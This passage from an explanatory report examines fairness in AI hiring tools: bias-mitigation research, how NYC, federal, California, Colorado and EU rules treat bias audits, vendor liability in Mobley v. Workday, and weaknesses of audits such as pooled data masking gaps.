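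*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) is more encouraging. It proposes that models can often recognise the relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify it and decide what follows from it at the same time. It therefore splits the task, so that the model first works out which differences matter and then makes the decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this did significantly better than asking for the answer in one step, even when the one-step method had an unfair advantage from a simulated leak of the test.

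In some uses, a developer can avoid the choice that produces the bias. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but an English translation normally has to use "he" or "she". Google Translate addressed this by showing both versions, an example Wang and colleagues cite. The software may still rate "he is a doctor" as more likely, but the user can pick the right translation.

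## What does the law require, and can existing tests meet it?

None of the main American or European bias laws requires anyone to remove all bias from a model. Most ask for something much narrower.

| Law or rule | What it asks for | What it applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Published selection rates by sex and race | A hiring or promotion tool | In force |
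| Title VII (federal) | A business justification for unequal results, if someone sues | An employer's practice | In force, but federal agencies have retreated |
| California civil-rights rules | No audit, but testing counts as evidence | An employer's practice | In force |
| California privacy rules | An opt-out or appeal, unless a hiring tool works without unlawful discrimination | A type of decision | From January 1, 2027 |
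| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notices, records and human review | A type of decision | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Checks for bias and steps to reduce it | A system's intended purpose | From December 2, 2027 for hiring |

According to the general impossibility argument, every model will treat groups unequally in some use or population. If so, no model could meet a law that let companies sell only models certified as fair for every purpose, but nothing in the table imposes that requirement. The argument doesn't show that any particular use is unfair, so a court examining how one employer screened teachers would still need evidence about that screening.

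Some other rules apply to models in general. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their methods for detecting bias in training data, where applicable, but not to prove that the model is fair. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order concerns political slant more than discrimination, but the impossibility argument would apply to it if someone read it as requiring neutrality in every answer.

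Unreliable tests and dishonest providers are a bigger legal problem, because they can undermine evidence about a single use too.

### New York's ratio without a pass mark

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest one. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 60% and keep using the tool, though the figure could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

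If a language model answers "interview" or "reject", the old audit easily meets this requirement. If it produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample, which can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The published ratio is 92%. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them come from group A and six from group B, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 43%.

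The law covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. Under the city's rules, that output must also be the only factor in the decision, carry more weight than any other, or overrule a conclusion reached another way. A model that writes résumé summaries for a manager therefore probably falls outside the law, even though the summaries that Zollo and colleagues tested led to unequal interview rates.

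Pooling data across positions and employers is a more serious problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that researchers who studied pymetrics found that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to do this. The rules let an auditor use data from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on the result, so the audit may include none of its own applicants. When data are pooled, opposite gaps in different jobs can cancel out, as they did in the pymetrics data. An auditor could show these gaps by publishing each position's rates next to the pooled ones.

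### Federal law after the retreat from disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination in employment. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. Paired-prompt tests are more relevant to disparate treatment, and selection rates are more relevant to disparate impact.

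A disparate-impact case can have three steps. The applicant first has to identify a practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served its needs.

Existing tests handle the first step well if the employer keeps records for each position. The second step is harder because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Sarah Bana, one of the pymetrics researchers, suggests in Human Resources Director's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that employers advance a small random sample of the candidates the software would have rejected, then track how they perform. This would also give an auditor some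 of the data needed to check equalized odds.

The third step makes partial mitigation legally useful. If one screening model has an eight-point gap and another picks equally good workers with a two-point gap, an applicant could argue that the employer should have used the second, without having to show that it is free of bias.

Title VII also restricts mitigation. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. If screening software counts as such a test, an employer couldn't use the separate cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues proposed to equalise error rates. The correction that Karvonen and Marks made inside their models may be easier to defend, because it applies the same formula to every applicant.

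The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact liability. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department declared the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule unlawful. Neither action changes the statute, so applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from federal agencies.

A December 2025 executive order extended the campaign to state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but civil rights advocates warned that new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

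### California and Colorado

California's civil-rights rules have explicitly covered automated employment decisions since October 2025. They don't require a bias audit, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results.

From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will give businesses a different incentive to test for bias. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that a business must offer people an opt-out, or an appeal to a human, when software replaces human judgment in a significant decision. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if the business uses it only to assess ability to perform and it works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A paired-prompt test and selection rates for the position would both help support a claim to this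 exemption.

Colorado has moved away from testing. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026, and the state replaced the law in May, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires no bias audit. A company must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about a job, a loan, housing or certain other services. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. They can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

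Some of these duties would help an auditor anyway. Developers must tell their customers about material updates, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings, and keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. An employer could use these notices to decide when an old audit no longer applies. But a developer must send them only if it offered the product for such decisions.

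Colorado's act also excludes software that only summarises information for a human reviewer without producing a score, recommendation or similar inference. This could leave résumé summaries outside the notice rules, as in New York, though ordinary discrimination law still applies to the hiring decision.

Enforcement may be light. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general's rules were still in draft in October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules.

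### Europe's postponed duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the EU's rules for high-risk AI until December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

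Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to examine its data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act sets no maximum fairness gap. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, so the provider of a hiring system needs evidence about hiring rather than unrelated uses.

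Europe doesn't yet have an official test for this. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

The rules don't apply to systems on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the bias duties as long as the design stayed much the same. Replacing the tool's language model would probably count as a significant change, but adding a filter might not.

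The amendment also makes some audits easier by letting more organisations use sensitive personal data to look for bias. The AI Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The permission now also covers companies that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. Under the amendment, this wider permission creates no duty to test.

The conditions for using real data about, say, ethnicity or religion are strict. An organisation may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. A paired-prompt test with invented names often doesn't need it, but a comparison of selection rates among real applicants does. Another condition bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make outside audits harder. Auditors who pool only the counts for each group, as Biswas and colleagues proposed, may find it easier to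 comply.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much. But the delay also gives companies 16 more months, from August 2026 to December 2027, to bring hiring tools to market before anyone has to meet the Act's bias requirements.

### Who answers for a rented model?

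In New York, the employer must get an audit, even if a vendor built the tool. Bana advises employers to require position-level selection rates in their vendor contracts, since they may not be able to get the rates otherwise.

Colorado divides responsibility according to fault. If a screening tool leads to illegal discrimination, a court can hold the developer liable to the extent that the employer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. The employer remains responsible for its own acts. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor can't use its contracts to pass the whole risk to its customers.

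This helps less with general-purpose models. A provider that neither markets nor configures its chatbot for hiring may avoid Colorado's developer duties even if an employer uses it to reject people. Similarly, under the EU's rules, an employer that turns a chatbot into a hiring system takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. In both places, the employer could be responsible for a model it can't inspect.

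*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American case on vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its products. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge let him argue that Workday had acted as its customers' agent because they had delegated part of their screening to it. In 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action.

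Workday later argued that California's civil-rights law did not apply to it. The judge called this "odd" for a company based in California, because it would expose Workday to the laws of every other state and of foreign countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the challenged claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), which include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

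Under these rulings, a vendor can't escape such a case just because it isn't the employer. They don't establish that Workday discriminated, or what a bias audit would have to show in Workday's defence. They also give little guidance on the company that supplies a language model to a hiring vendor, since that company may not know its model is screening anyone.

### Stereotypes without a decision

Discrimination law mostly covers particular activities, such as hiring, lending, housing and the supply of services. A picture of a male doctor or a bedtime story about a female nurse doesn't deny anybody a job or a loan, so there is often no legal standard to judge it by.

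Hacker and colleagues examine this gap in *Generative Discrimination* (2024), which focuses on European law. They separate demeaning or abusive content from subtler imbalances, such as an image generator that mostly draws white men in important jobs. The cumulative effect of such pictures can be discriminatory even if no single picture is. They sort outputs into discriminatory content, harassment, and legally hard cases, which include unbalanced content, harmful stereotypes and misclassification.

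Content can be illegal without an identifiable victim if it is closely connected to an activity that discrimination law covers. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer had discriminated by publicly announcing that it would not hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had brought the case. A court would probably reach the same result if an employer published a similar advert written by a chatbot. Abuse aimed at a worker or customer could be harassment. A stereotyped story that someone generates for fun is much less likely to fall under either rule.

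Hacker and colleagues want providers and deployers to be liable for discriminatory outputs and want the EU to require testing and auditing for generative AI. The 2026 amendment permits the use of sensitive data for such testing but doesn't require that testing outside high-risk uses. The law therefore requires least for open-ended content, where the argument that no model can be fair across all its uses is also most convincing.

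### False assurance, or no evidence at all

Critics worry that required audits reassure people too easily. Human Resources Director describes employers who ask whether a tool has passed an audit, receive a report and ask nothing further. The pymetrics results justify this worry, because the pooled figures met the four-fifths rule while the figures for many individual positions did not.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, point out that an audit can also approve a system with the wrong goal. American hospitals decided who needed extra care using an algorithm that predicted patients' future costs. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients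 selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for audits that give technical authority to a political choice of this kind. They still consider audits necessary, but want them to examine who chose the goal and why. Researchers found the hospital problem by comparing scores with patients' health, so an audit that includes such a comparison can detect this kind of error.

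The argument for keeping audits is that little else would reveal a disparity between groups. Colorado's new law doesn't require anyone to compare outcomes between groups, although PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents it as a shift towards real-world outcomes. In the worked résumé audit, 57% of applications with white names and 54% of those with Black names got an interview. No rejected applicant could have detected that gap from a notice about their own case.

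Voluntary research is an unreliable substitute. The pymetrics study was possible only because the vendor agreed to share its data, and Lichtenberg reports that the researchers fear their findings could discourage other companies from sharing theirs. Lawsuits can force disclosure but are slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding which claims could proceed.

The evidence favours fixing the audits over abolishing them. New York could require audits to report selection rates for each position, with margins of error and the version of the tool tested. Employers already have the data on their hiring decisions, though many applicants don't state their race. For positions with few applicants, the result would often be inconclusive, and auditors should report it that way instead of combining data across positions until the tool passes.
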